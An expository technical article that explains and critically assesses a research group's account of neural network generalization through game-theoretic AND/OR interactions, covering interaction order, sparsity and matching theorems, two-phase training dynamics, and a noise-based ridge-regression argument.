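# Interaction complexity as an account of how neural networks learn and generalize

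## What an interaction is and how its complexity is measured

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its parameters until its outputs on a set of training examples are close to the right answers. Its users care about how well it generalizes, meaning how well it does on examples it wasn't trained on. Doing well on the training examples doesn't guarantee this, because a large network has enough parameters to memorize them, including any wrong labels, and a network that did only that would be useless on new data. Yet in practice, large networks often predict new data well. Researchers in deep learning theory have long asked why, and also when in training a network starts to learn patterns that hold only for its training examples.

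Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has proposed an account of how neural networks learn and generalize that starts from a single input, such as a photograph or a sentence. The group rewrites the network's output on that input as a sum of effects, called interactions, each of which belongs to a set of patches or words. According to the group, interactions tend to carry over to new data when they involve few parts of the input but not when they involve many, and a network in training first discards interactions and then learns more complex ones. The significance of these claims depends on what an interaction is and how its complexity is measured.

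### Overfitting and the loss gap

A loss is a number that grows as a network's outputs move away from the right answers. The training loss is its average over the examples the network learns from, and the test loss is its average over examples kept out of training. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss. It is the usual measure of overfitting, which is learning patterns that lower the training loss but do not help on new data. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the gap to identify when overfitting starts. The gap stays small for a first stretch of training and then widens quickly. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides training the same way, into a normal learning phase with a gap near zero and an overfitting phase in which the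 gap grows.

A network can still be improving while the gap widens, because the test loss can keep falling while the training loss falls faster. Zhang and colleagues report that test accuracy keeps rising after the gap opens, because the network is learning both kinds of patterns at once. These papers therefore use "overfitting" in a weaker sense than the everyday one, in which performance on new data has begun to decline.

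### Masking and the AND interaction

To find out what one part of an input contributes, a researcher can remove it and see how the output changes. But an image network needs a whole image, so the group masks a patch by replacing it with a fixed baseline value, such as the average colour over all images. For a language model, the baseline can be a special token that stands for a hidden word. The units they mask are called input variables, and can be image patches, words, or clusters of points in a 3D scan.

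The method also needs the output to be a single number. For a classifier, the group usually uses log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 4 means about 98%.

Write v(T) for the output when the variables in the set T stay in place and everything else is masked. The AND interaction of a set S is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

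where |S| is the number of variables in S. For one variable this is v(a) − v(none), the change that a makes alone. For a pair it is v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none), or what the two add together beyond what each adds alone. With larger sets the alternating signs do the same job: they strip out everything that smaller subsets already account for and leave the part that appears only when every member of S is present. In a sentence with the phrase "raining cats and dogs", Zhang and colleagues would expect the words of the phrase to have an interaction of their own, one that pushes the output towards "heavy rain" and vanishes if any of the words is masked.

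Three variables are enough to show the arithmetic. The outputs in the table are invented. The last column is for the OR interaction, covered later.

| Set | Output v with only this set present | AND effect | OR effect, if the whole output counts as OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | – |
| a | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b | 3 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | −1 |
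| b, c | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The pair ab has the effect 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. The triple abc has the effect 4 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 1. Four AND effects are non-zero, and they sum to 4, the output on the full input. The variable c changes the output only when a and b are both present.

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, in which players form coalitions and each coalition earns a payoff. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, gave each coalition a "dividend", the part of its payoff left after subtracting the dividends of all smaller coalitions within it. The idea may date from 1959, since Hart, in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, credits Harsanyi's solution to papers from both 1959 and 1963. If the players are input variables and the payoff is the network's output, the dividend is the AND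 interaction. Sharing each dividend equally among the members of its coalition gives the Shapley value, a standard way to credit individual players. In the example, a gets 1 + 0.75 + 0.33, or about 2.08, b gets about 1.58 and c gets 0.33.

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied the dividend to the outputs of trained networks. By 2024 the group counted more than thirty papers in its interaction programme, some with co-authors at Sun Yat-sen University, Zhejiang University and other institutes in China. The papers build closely on one another. The two theorems below and the finding that complex interactions generalize worse all come from this programme, so a later paper in the series that cites them as settled is citing the group's own work.

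### Order, and the strength at each order

The group measures an interaction's complexity by its order, which is the number of variables in its set. A three-word phrase has order 3. In the example, the absolute effects add up to 1.5 for order 1, 1.5 for order 2, and 1 for order 3. The group plots these totals for each order to show how complex a network's interactions are at a given moment in training.

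The totals include only salient interactions, those whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. The rest are treated as noise. The threshold varies between papers. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) set it at 5% of the largest effect for the input and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, used 3% of the average distance between the output on the full input and the output with everything masked, and Cheng and colleagues used 2% of a similar average.

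Order is a crude measure of complexity because it depends only on how many variables take part, not on what they are. An interaction among three neighbouring patches of sky has the same order as one among an eye, a wheel and a shadow. Order also depends on how finely the input is divided. Cutting every patch in two raises an interaction that needs the whole of two patches from order 2 to order 4, even though the network has not changed. With finer divisions, computing all the interactions soon becomes impossible, because an input with n variables has $2^n$ masked versions. Ten patches need 1,024 runs of the network for each image and twenty need more than a million, which is why Ren, Zhang and colleagues picked ten patches at random from each image and computed the interactions among those.

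### OR interactions and the split

Some patterns look complicated when described only with AND effects. Suppose a film review contains both "boring" and "disappointing", and either word alone lowers the score by 1, but having both lowers it no further. The AND formula gives −1 to each word and +1 to the pair, which only cancels the double count. An OR interaction, an effect that appears when at least one variable in a set is present, describes the same pattern with a single −1. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables, and an OR among ten would take 1,023 AND effects of alternating sign.

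Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, define the OR effect of a non-empty set S as

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T),$$

where N is the set of all variables and N \ T is what remains after T is masked. It is the AND formula turned inside out. If one swaps the roles of "present" and "masked", an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction with its sign reversed, and the group uses this to carry its proofs over from one kind to the other.

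One could describe any output with AND effects alone or with OR effects alone, so a mixture needs a rule for dividing the output between them. Li and Zhang let each masked output be the sum of two parts,

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) - \gamma_T,$$

and compute AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. The numbers $\gamma_T$, one for each masked input, are free. An optimizer chooses them so as to make the total absolute effect, summed over all AND and OR interactions, as small as it can. Statisticians know this kind of penalty from the Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with many zeros. The authors also let the optimizer ignore a small error in each output, up to about 5% of the difference between the full and the fully masked input, which removes still more minor effects.

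In the three-variable example, the all-AND description has four non-zero effects and a total of 4, while the all-OR description in the last column of the table has seven and a total of 13. The rule therefore selects the all-AND description over the all-OR one. No mixture can have a total below 4, because the effects have to add up to the full output, but a mixture can equal 4. One such mixture has an effect of 0.5 for a, an AND effect of 2 and an OR effect of 0.5 for the pair ab, and the same effect of 1 for the triple. It reproduces every output in the table, but it puts 0.5 at order 1 and 2.5 at order 2, where the all-AND description has 1.5 at each. The same outputs can therefore have two different complexity profiles under the same rule.

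In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), from the same group, call the split ambiguous and say that it brings considerable uncertainty into the extracted interactions. They look for interactions shared by different networks trained on the same task, which narrows the choice. How far the ambiguity shifts the order profiles of real networks has to be tested empirically, because a toy example with three variables cannot settle it.

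### The matching theorem

The group's most prominent argument that interactions are a faithful explanation is a theorem. Any input with n variables can be masked in $2^n$ ways. For each of them, the network's output equals the output with everything masked, plus all AND effects whose variables are all present, plus all OR effects with at least one variable present. In the example with AND effects only, leaving a and c unmasked triggers the effects of a (1), c (0) and ac (0), and the output is 1. Leaving a and b unmasked gives 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.

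This theorem is an identity that holds for any function. There are $2^n$ outputs and, if we use only AND effects, $2^n$ effects, counting the fully masked output as one of them. The formula for I(S) gives the only effects whose sums reproduce all the outputs. The theorem therefore holds equally for a trained network, an untrained network, and a table of random numbers.

The theorem guarantees that the interactions reproduce the network's outputs on masked versions of a single input, but it cannot show that the network works by detecting ANDs and ORs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues write that a non-zero effect means the network "must equivalently encode" an AND relationship. The word "equivalently" matters because, as they acknowledge, no neuron has to represent that relationship. The same network has a different set of effects on a second photograph, and whether the two sets overlap has to be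 measured. A salient interaction also need not be a concept in the ordinary sense. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such an interaction an "interactive concept" in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, but they acknowledge that no theory ensures that it matches a concept in human cognition.

### The sparsity theorem

A trained network would differ from a table of random numbers in that a few interactions account for nearly all of the network's output. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out to prove this under three conditions. Let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average output over all masked inputs with exactly $m$ variables left unmasked, minus the output when every variable is masked.

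1. The network has no interactions above some order M.
2. The average output never falls as more variables are present: $\bar u^{(m')} \le \bar u^{(m)}$ whenever m′ ≤ m.
3. Masking does not make the average output collapse: $\bar u^{(m')} \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u^{(m)}$ for some positive constant p.

The conclusion is that the number of salient interactions of each order k is at most of the size of

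$$\frac{\bar u^{(1)}}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}\; n^{\,p+\delta},$$

where τ is the salience threshold, δ is a correction to the exponent, and $\eta^{(k)}$ is the share of the order-k effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. A power of n grows far more slowly than $2^n$, so most interactions must be negligible.

The bound relies heavily on the third condition. Setting m′ = 1 and m = n in that condition shows that the output on the full input is at most $n^p$ times the average output with a single variable present. The interactions must add up to this output, which limits how many of them can exceed the threshold unless large effects of opposite sign cancel. The bound has $\eta^{(k)}$ in its denominator to account for this cancellation, so it is uninformative if $\eta^{(k)}$ is exponentially small. In the three-variable example, the averages are 0.5, 1.5 and 4, so the second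 condition holds, and the third holds once p reaches about 2.4.

Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences and treating ten words from each as the input variables. The second condition held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model, and p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. The models had on average about 29 to 51 salient interactions out of a possible 1,024, while the theorem's bound was roughly 184 to 293. The counts varied widely between sentences (for OPT-1.3B the standard deviation was 52 on a mean of 29). Sentences that broke the second condition had more salient interactions, about 43 to 80, but this is still few. Interactions are thus sparser than the theorem requires, and they are also sparse where it does not apply, which suggests that the theorem explains only part of the sparsity.

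The first condition assumes that the highest-order interactions are absent. This assumption was mild in the experiments, where M was 9 with ten variables, because it excluded only the interaction among all ten words. Still, a theorem that assumes this does not prove that trained networks avoid complex interactions. The evidence for that comes from measurements of the same three models, in which high-order effects were usually close to zero.

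They also list cases in which sparsity fails. If the task is to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, every bit matters to every answer, the average output does not rise steadily as more bits are present, and the interactions may not be sparse. Random noise in the output spoils sparsity too. They conclude that sparsity comes from the kind of task, one on which a network can still make sensible guesses when part of the input is hidden, and not from the architecture. Later papers quote the theorem in a shorter form, in which the number of salient interactions grows as a power of n, but the power differs: 0.9 to 1.2 in Zhang and colleagues, 1.5 to 2 in Cheng and colleagues, and 1.9 to 2.2 in Ren, Zhang and colleagues. With ten variables, any of these powers gives far fewer than the 1,024 possible interactions unless the constant in front is large.

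### The other meaning of "order"

The same group also uses "order" for a second quantity, which is easy to confuse with the first. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) always measure how much a pair of variables, i and j, adds jointly when some other variables, the context, are also present. They take the output with both i and j present, subtract the output with only i and the output with only j, and add back the output with neither. This is the same sum as for the AND interaction of a pair, except that the context stays unmasked throughout. They average the result over all contexts of m variables and call m the order. Their order is therefore the number of variables in the context, whereas the order of an AND interaction is the number of variables that interact.

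For the pair ab in the example, the effect is 1.5 with an empty context. With c as the context, it is 4 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5, which is the AND effect of ab plus the AND effect of abc. In general, the effect in a context of m variables includes the effects of all AND interactions that contain the pair and anywhere from zero to m of those variables. If a network had only one AND interaction, between a and b, that interaction would have order 2 in the first sense but would be equally strong at every order in the sense of Deng and colleagues.

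The findings seem contradictory if the two meanings of "order" are confused. Deng and colleagues tested image and tabular classifiers and found strong effects for contexts of fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the variables, and weak effects near one half. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 images showed this pattern throughout training. Ren, Zhang and colleagues used the first meaning and found that middle orders dominate before training starts. Both findings can be true of the same network. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the context-size meaning and also reports that middle orders are the weakest, so a paper's date doesn't indicate which meaning it uses.

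## The claim that networks first discard interactions and then learn more complex ones

Researchers can track how the orders of a network's interactions change during training by saving copies of the network and computing the interactions in each one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this for a range of small networks and reported that training has two phases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments later that year and added a mathematical argument for why the phases should occur.

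In their account, a network with random starting parameters has most of its interaction strength at the middle orders, so a plot of strength against order is shaped like a spindle. During the first phase, the middle and high orders shrink towards zero and the low orders grow, until the network has almost only simple interactions. During the second phase, the network learns interactions of increasingly high order, and some networks finish with many interactions of middle and high order. They interpret the first phase as the removal of noise and the second as a slow change from underfitting, in which a network has too few useful patterns, to overfitting.

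The spindle shape arises because there are more possible sets of variables at middle orders than at low or high ones. With ten variables, there are 10 possible sets of one variable, 252 of five and 10 of nine. If every interaction in an untrained network is random and about equally large, the total strength at order 5 will be about 25 times the total at order 1, because it adds up about 25 times as many effects. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that if all the effects come from one normal distribution centred on zero, the expected strength at order $k$ is proportional to $\binom{n}{k}$, the number of possible sets of $k$ variables. On this explanation, an untrained network has no particular bias towards moderately complex patterns, and the interactions it loses in the first phase were never learned.

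### The experiments

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained networks in fifteen pairings of network and dataset, and report both phases in every network. The image classifiers were LeNet, AlexNet and three sizes of VGG, all convolutional designs from 2014 or earlier. They learned to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), bird species (CUB-200-2011) and a cut-down set of ImageNet photographs (Tiny-ImageNet). BERT-Tiny and BERT-Medium, two small language models, learned to tell positive from negative sentences (SST-2), and DGCNN learned to classify 3D shapes made of points (ShapeNet). All the networks trained for 512 epochs, or passes through the training data, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples. The experiments cover a wide range of tasks but few kinds of network design. For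 example, none of the image classifiers is a residual network, although most later convolutional image networks are.

Each input had ten randomly sampled variables. For the language models, these were ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and for DGCNN they were ten of thirty clusters of points. For the image networks, masking was applied to the output of the first layer or two, which had processed the whole image, rather than to the photograph itself. This output was divided into an 8 × 8 grid (7 × 7 for MNIST), and the sampled cells were set to zero.

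The cells outside the sample stayed in place throughout, so the orders in the plots count only sampled cells. Suppose a pattern needs two of the sampled cells and three of the others. It counts as order 2, even though it involves five cells. A plot can therefore show that a network relies on more or fewer of the ten sampled variables at once, but it can't show how many parts of the whole image a pattern needs.

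Ren, Zhang and colleagues used mostly the same networks and datasets but trained for 256 epochs, except for DGCNN, which again had 512. They kept the learning rate constant. Computing the interactions of one input took 35 to 40 seconds, and they averaged the results over 50 test inputs for each network. Their figures show six snapshots per network. They place the first phase between the second and third snapshots, and the second phase between the third and sixth. They omit error bars "for clarity", so the figures don't show how much the curves would change with different starting parameters or another 50 inputs. Because the same pattern appears in so many networks, it is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the timing of the phases in any one network is less certain.

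They also gave wrong labels to 1% of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5% in CUB-200-2011, to make overfitting more pronounced. A network can only fit a random label by memorizing the example, so the wrong labels probably made the second phase look stronger on those three datasets. But they can't be its only cause, because Ren, Zhang and colleagues saw both phases on SST-2, Tiny-ImageNet and ShapeNet, where they report no added label noise, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues confined wrong labels to a separate experiment.

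### Whether the first phase removes anything

A network's outputs grow much larger during training, and its interactions grow with them. To compare epochs, Ren, Zhang and colleagues divide the total interaction strength at each order by that epoch's average over all orders. Their plots therefore show the relative strength of each order, not its absolute strength.

This makes it hard to tell whether complex interactions disappear or only become a smaller share of the total. For example, a hypothetical network might start with a strength of 1 at low orders and 9 at middle orders. If training raises the low orders to 91 and doesn't change the middle orders, the middle orders' share falls from 90% to 9%. The spindle would seem to collapse on a rescaled plot, even though the network had discarded no interactions.

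The salience threshold has a similar effect. Ren, Zhang and colleagues set it at 3% of the average change in output when they mask all ten variables. If they recompute it for each snapshot, as their formula implies, the threshold rises as the outputs grow. An interaction with a constant effect of 0.1 would then be salient when the average change is 1 (a threshold of 0.03) but would count as noise once the change reached 10 (a threshold of 0.3).

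The earlier experiments may be better evidence that networks really remove interactions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues define strength as a raw total, computed separately for positive and negative effects, and they describe middle- and high-order interactions as weakening in the first phase. If their plots follow that definition, the decline is real. But they do not give a value for the threshold, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from interactions that fell below it.

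The distinction may not matter much for generalization. A prediction depends on the combined effect of all the interactions, so a complex interaction that simple ones outweigh a hundred to one will rarely change the answer. Still, it is safer to say that the network comes to rely mostly on simple interactions in the first phase than to say that it eliminates complex ones.

The totals at each order also don't show which interactions they include. In principle, a network could lose some interactions in the first phase and relearn them in the second. Ren, Zhang and colleagues accept that this may happen to a few, but they don't see it as a problem for the account because they consider the vast majority of the early interactions meaningless and the later ones the target of learning.

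### The alignment with the loss gap

The loss gap connects the two phases to overfitting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that it stays small throughout the first phase and widens rapidly soon after the second begins. Ren, Zhang and colleagues credit that earlier paper with discovering this alignment between the gap and the phases.

This agreement follows from how Zhang, Lin and colleagues defined the phases. They marked the epoch at which each network's gap started to grow and took it as the end of the first phase and the start of the second. They would have got the same agreement with any other measure in place of order.

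Ren, Zhang and colleagues report that just before the marked epoch, most of the networks had only interactions of the lowest orders left, and that the orders rose afterwards. The definition doesn't guarantee this result. The spindle could have lasted long after the gap opened, or the orders could have begun to rise while the gap was still near zero. So there is some evidence that a network's interactions are close to their simplest when the gap begins to open. They say that they verified the alignment, but they describe no way of finding the turning point that doesn't depend on the loss. With six snapshots per network, they could in any case only place it between two snapshots.

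A rough match is also easy to get, because any quantity that falls early in training and rises later will track the gap to some extent. The gap starts near zero in every network, since a network that has learned nothing does equally badly on training and test examples. It then grows in any network that comes to fit its training examples better than new ones.

A stricter test would find the turning point without using the loss, for instance by taking the epoch with the lowest average order. One could then check whether that epoch and the epoch when the gap opens vary together across networks and random initializations. The networks should differ enough for this, since Ren, Zhang and colleagues note that the length of the phases depends on the architecture.

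The published curves are also averages over inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues say that overfitting starts at different times for different training examples. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), a later paper from the group, reports that interactions of rising order appear only on some samples. A slow rise in the average could hide a sharp rise on a minority of inputs, while interactions on the rest stay simple.

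The same 2025 paper calls the two stages the "learning phase" and the "overfitting phase", although test accuracy is still rising when the second phase begins. The claim is therefore about when overfitted features begin to appear, not the best time to stop training. Stopping at the start of the second phase would miss further gains in test accuracy.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues suggest a narrower use. A developer could track each training example separately, treat a rise in its high-order interactions as a warning, and then remove the example or stop training on it early. They do not report testing this.

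### "Learn, then prune"

In the published version, the network first discards interactions left over from its random starting parameters and then learns more complex ones. Some summaries reverse this order and describe the account as "learn, then prune". The group did once make a claim closer to that summary, but in a different line of work and with a different measure.

In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a trained teacher network. They wanted to explain why students often do better than networks that learn from the raw data alone. One of their hypotheses was that a network without a teacher takes "detours", trying out many visual concepts in early epochs and later dropping those that don't help. A network learning to recognize birds might at first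 use the head, belly, tail and a nearby branch, and later ignore the branch.

To test this, they estimated how much random noise each small region of an image could take before the features in a chosen layer of the network changed noticeably. If a region tolerates little noise, the layer must be using it. A region counted as a concept if it tolerated less noise than the average background region, by more than a set margin. They then computed

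$$\rho = \frac{|S_M|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_M|},$$

where $S_j$ is the set of concepts on the object itself after epoch j, and M is the last epoch. A network that keeps every concept it ever uses has a ρ of 1.

Networks that learned from raw data had values from about 0.33 to 0.61, so by the end they had dropped between two fifths and two thirds of the regions they had used at some point. Students usually kept more. In one layer of a VGG-16 trained on bird images, the student scored 0.66 and the network without a teacher scored 0.50. Cheng, Chen and colleagues attributed the exceptions to the shallow design of AlexNet and VGG-11. That can't be the full explanation, because in another layer of the deeper VGG-16 the student scored lower than the network without a teacher on two of the three datasets (0.32 against 0.43, and 0.35 against 0.46).

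The ratio ρ shows that networks stop using some of what they once used, but not when they stop. A network that drops half of its regions in the second epoch and spends the rest of training picking up new ones could have the same ρ as one that learns steadily and prunes at the end. A region that crosses the margin for a single epoch also enters the denominator and then counts as discarded. And because ρ covers only the object, it would miss the branch in the paper's own example.

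They took the order of events from the information-bottleneck theory, in which a network later in training compresses what it has learned. They also concede that learning and discarding have no clear boundary, since a network may do both in the same epoch. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) restates the hypothesis with "knowledge points" in place of visual concepts.

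The 2020 and 2024 claims are compatible because they are about different things. The 2020 measure identifies the regions that a layer inside the network uses, and it doesn't measure anything like the order of an interaction. Interactions show which regions act together on the final output. If the bird classifier stops using the branch and starts to combine head, belly and tail in a single interaction, it has discarded a region by the 2020 measure even though its interactions have become more complex. Because the two measures differ in this way, the distillation results are not evidence for the two phases.

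### Fine-tuned language models

The networks in the 2024 experiments were tiny compared with current language models. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, one model each from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and a Gemma 3. They fine-tuned these models, which means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. The examples covered emotions in text, legal reasoning and general instructions. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

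This study tracked individual interactions and classed them as removed, preserved or newly emerged. Nearly all removals happened in a very short first stage, within roughly the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out, and almost none of them appeared in a second language model with a different architecture. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of them, weighted by strength, also appeared in the second model. After the first stage, fine-tuning added many new high-order interactions whose effects again largely cancelled out. The study reports that their growth was closely associated with a widening loss gap.

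This looks like the two phases again, with complex interactions removed first and others learned later, but the starting point is different. A model about to be fine-tuned has already been trained for a long time, and its interactions come from that training, even if many of them are useless. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues regard the removed ones as noise, which may be right, but this noise isn't the spindle of a random network. For these interactions, "learn, then prune" is a reasonable description after all. If the two-phase account also holds for the original training, a fine-tuned model would have discarded interactions, learned new ones, and then done both again. The experiments can't show whether it does, because they start after the original training.

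The definitions of the three groups also favour the result to some extent. If $\Omega_t$ is the set of salient interactions after t steps, the preserved set $P_t$ and the newly emerged set $E_t$ are

$$P_t = P_{t-1} \cap \Omega_t, \qquad E_t = \Omega_t \setminus P_t.$$

An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every measured step. If it dips below once and comes back, it counts as newly emerged from then on, although the model had it all along. Interactions that hover around the threshold will therefore drift from the preserved group into the emerged group during training, and the count of new interactions can grow even if the model learns nothing new. The preserved group selects for strong and stable interactions, so it would probably look more reliable than the others in any case. Drift should matter less for the total strength of the new interactions,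 because those near the threshold are weak. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that both the number and the total strength of the new interactions rose, which suggests that drift doesn't fully explain the increase.

They conclude that large fine-tuning datasets may add little, since the useful stage ends so quickly. That is a strong conclusion to draw from LoRA runs on a handful of fairly small models. The study also comes from the same group as the 2024 papers and measures interactions the same way, so it extends the two-phase claim to new models but doesn't independently test it.

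## The mathematical argument that noise favours simple interactions

Ren, Zhang and colleagues try to derive the two phases from the effects of noise. The effect of a large set of variables is calculated from many network outputs, so random errors in those outputs disturb it more than they disturb the effect of a small set. The researchers treat training as a gradual fall in noise. While the noise is strong, a network performs best by relying on simple interactions, and learning complex ones becomes useful only as the noise fades.

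### Two models of noise in an untrained network

The spindle theorem of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) puts the noise directly in the interaction effects. If σ² is the variance of their normal distribution, the absolute value of an effect averages σ√(2/π), so the expected strength at order k is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

Positive and negative effects each contribute half of this. (The printed formula for each half should have σ/√(2π) instead of √(σ/2π), but the error is harmless because the factor is the same at every order.) With ten variables the curve peaks at order 5 and is symmetric, so orders 1 and 9 have the same strength.

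Ren, Zhang and colleagues put the noise in the network's outputs instead. Suppose the output on each masked input has its own independent error with variance σ². The effect of a set of k variables adds and subtracts $2^k$ of these outputs, one for each subset. The variances of independent errors add up whether the formula adds or subtracts the outputs, so the error in the effect has variance

$$2^k \sigma^2.$$

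The variance is 2σ² for one variable, 4σ² for a pair and 1,024σ² for a set of ten. The rest of the proof depends on this lemma.

The lemma implies a spindle with a different shape. If an untrained network's outputs were purely independent noise, the expected strength at order k would be proportional to $\binom{n}{k}2^{k/2}$. With ten variables, this peaks at order 6 rather than order 5 and is lopsided, with sixteen times as much strength at order 9 as at order 1. Both models produce a hump in the middle, so a plot with a hump doesn't show which one is right. Both also leave out the salience threshold and the optimizer that divides the output into AND and OR effects, either of which could move the peak.

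The models differ in how strongly errors on similar inputs are correlated. Suppose the errors on two masked inputs have a correlation of $\rho^d$, where d is the number of variables that are present in one and masked in the other. The variance of an order-k effect is then $(2-2\rho)^k\sigma^2$. With ρ = 0 the variance is $2^k\sigma^2$, as in the lemma. With ρ = 1/2 it is σ² at every order, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues assume. If ρ is above 1/2, complex interactions are less noisy than simple ones, and at ρ = 0.9 the spindle for ten variables peaks at order 3.

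Some correlation seems likely, because the same parameters produce all the outputs and masking one more patch often changes an output only a little. The spindles that both papers report peak at middle orders, which suggests that the correlation in untrained networks isn't very high. But this falls short of the full independence in the lemma, and it isn't evidence about errors later in training.

### Learning as a regression

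To describe a network partway through training, Ren, Zhang and colleagues start from the matching theorem, which lets them write the network's output on any masked version of an input as a weighted sum of triggers. Each set T of input variables has a trigger, which is 1 when every variable in T is present and 0 otherwise, and a weight $w_T$, which is the AND effect of T. They work only with ANDs, since the same proof carries over to ORs. The triggers are the same for every network with the same number of input variables, so training changes only the weights.

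They then take the weights of the finished network, w\*, as the target. Learning becomes a linear regression that fits the finished network's outputs on all $2^n$ masked versions of one input. Without noise, the best fit is simply w\*, which gives the end of training but none of the steps towards it. To get the steps, they add random noise to the triggers and look for the weights with the smallest expected error. Following the lemma, they give the trigger of a set of k variables a noise variance of $2^k\sigma^2$. The quantity to minimize is then

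$$\text{average squared error} \;+\; \sigma^2 \sum_{T} 2^{|T|}\, w_T^2 .$$

The second term appears because a weight multiplies the noise in its trigger along with the signal, so a large weight on a noisy trigger makes the output erratic. The solution is

$$\hat{w} = \left(J^\top J + 2^n\,\mathrm{diag}(c)\right)^{-1} J^\top J\, w^*,$$

where J is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each masked input and a column for each set, and c lists the noise variances $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$.

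This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the squares of the weights. Ridge regression usually applies the same penalty to every weight, but here the penalty doubles with each variable added to the interaction. The weight of a ten-variable interaction therefore has 512 times the penalty of a single variable's weight.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues represent the progress of training by changing σ². They assume that the noise is large early in training, when the parameters are still mostly random, and shrinks as the network learns. In support, they cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which they take to mean that training suppresses most of the noisy parameters and learns a small number of useful ones. Each value of σ² gives one set of best weights, so lowering σ² step by step shows how the weights change during the second phase. In the first phase, on their account,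 the network moves from its random starting interactions to the best weights under strong noise. They describe this move only in words and give no equation for the path, so they explain where the first phase ends but not how the network gets there.

### A case with two variables

Two variables are enough to see the penalty at work. Suppose the finished network has an effect of 1 for a, 1 for b and 1 for the pair, and an output of 0 when both are masked. Its outputs are then 0, 1, 1 and 3. The formula gives these weights:

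| Noise σ² | Constant (everything masked) | Each single variable | Pair | Single ÷ pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Strong noise shrinks all the effects, the pair's most of all. As the noise falls, the effects of the single variables recover first and the pair's recovers later, which is a small-scale version of the second phase. At σ² = 0.01, the effects of the single variables slightly exceed their final value because they make up for part of the pair's missing effect.

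Ren, Zhang and colleagues state the general result in terms of the matrix that turns w\* into the predicted weights. Each set has a row in this matrix, whose length indicates how strongly the network can express that interaction. They prove that all sets of the same order have rows of equal length, by symmetry, since renaming the variables changes nothing. They also state that a lower-order set always has a longer row than a higher-order one, and that the ratio of the two lengths falls as the noise falls. The conclusion depends on this second statement, which they check numerically over a range of noise levels and several values of n but do not prove.

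### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

The preference comes mostly from the doubling of the penalty. If all four weights in the example had the same penalty of 0.1, the single variables would each have a weight of 0.80 and the pair 0.84, so the regression wouldn't favour simple interactions. The argument therefore depends on having good reasons for the penalty to double.

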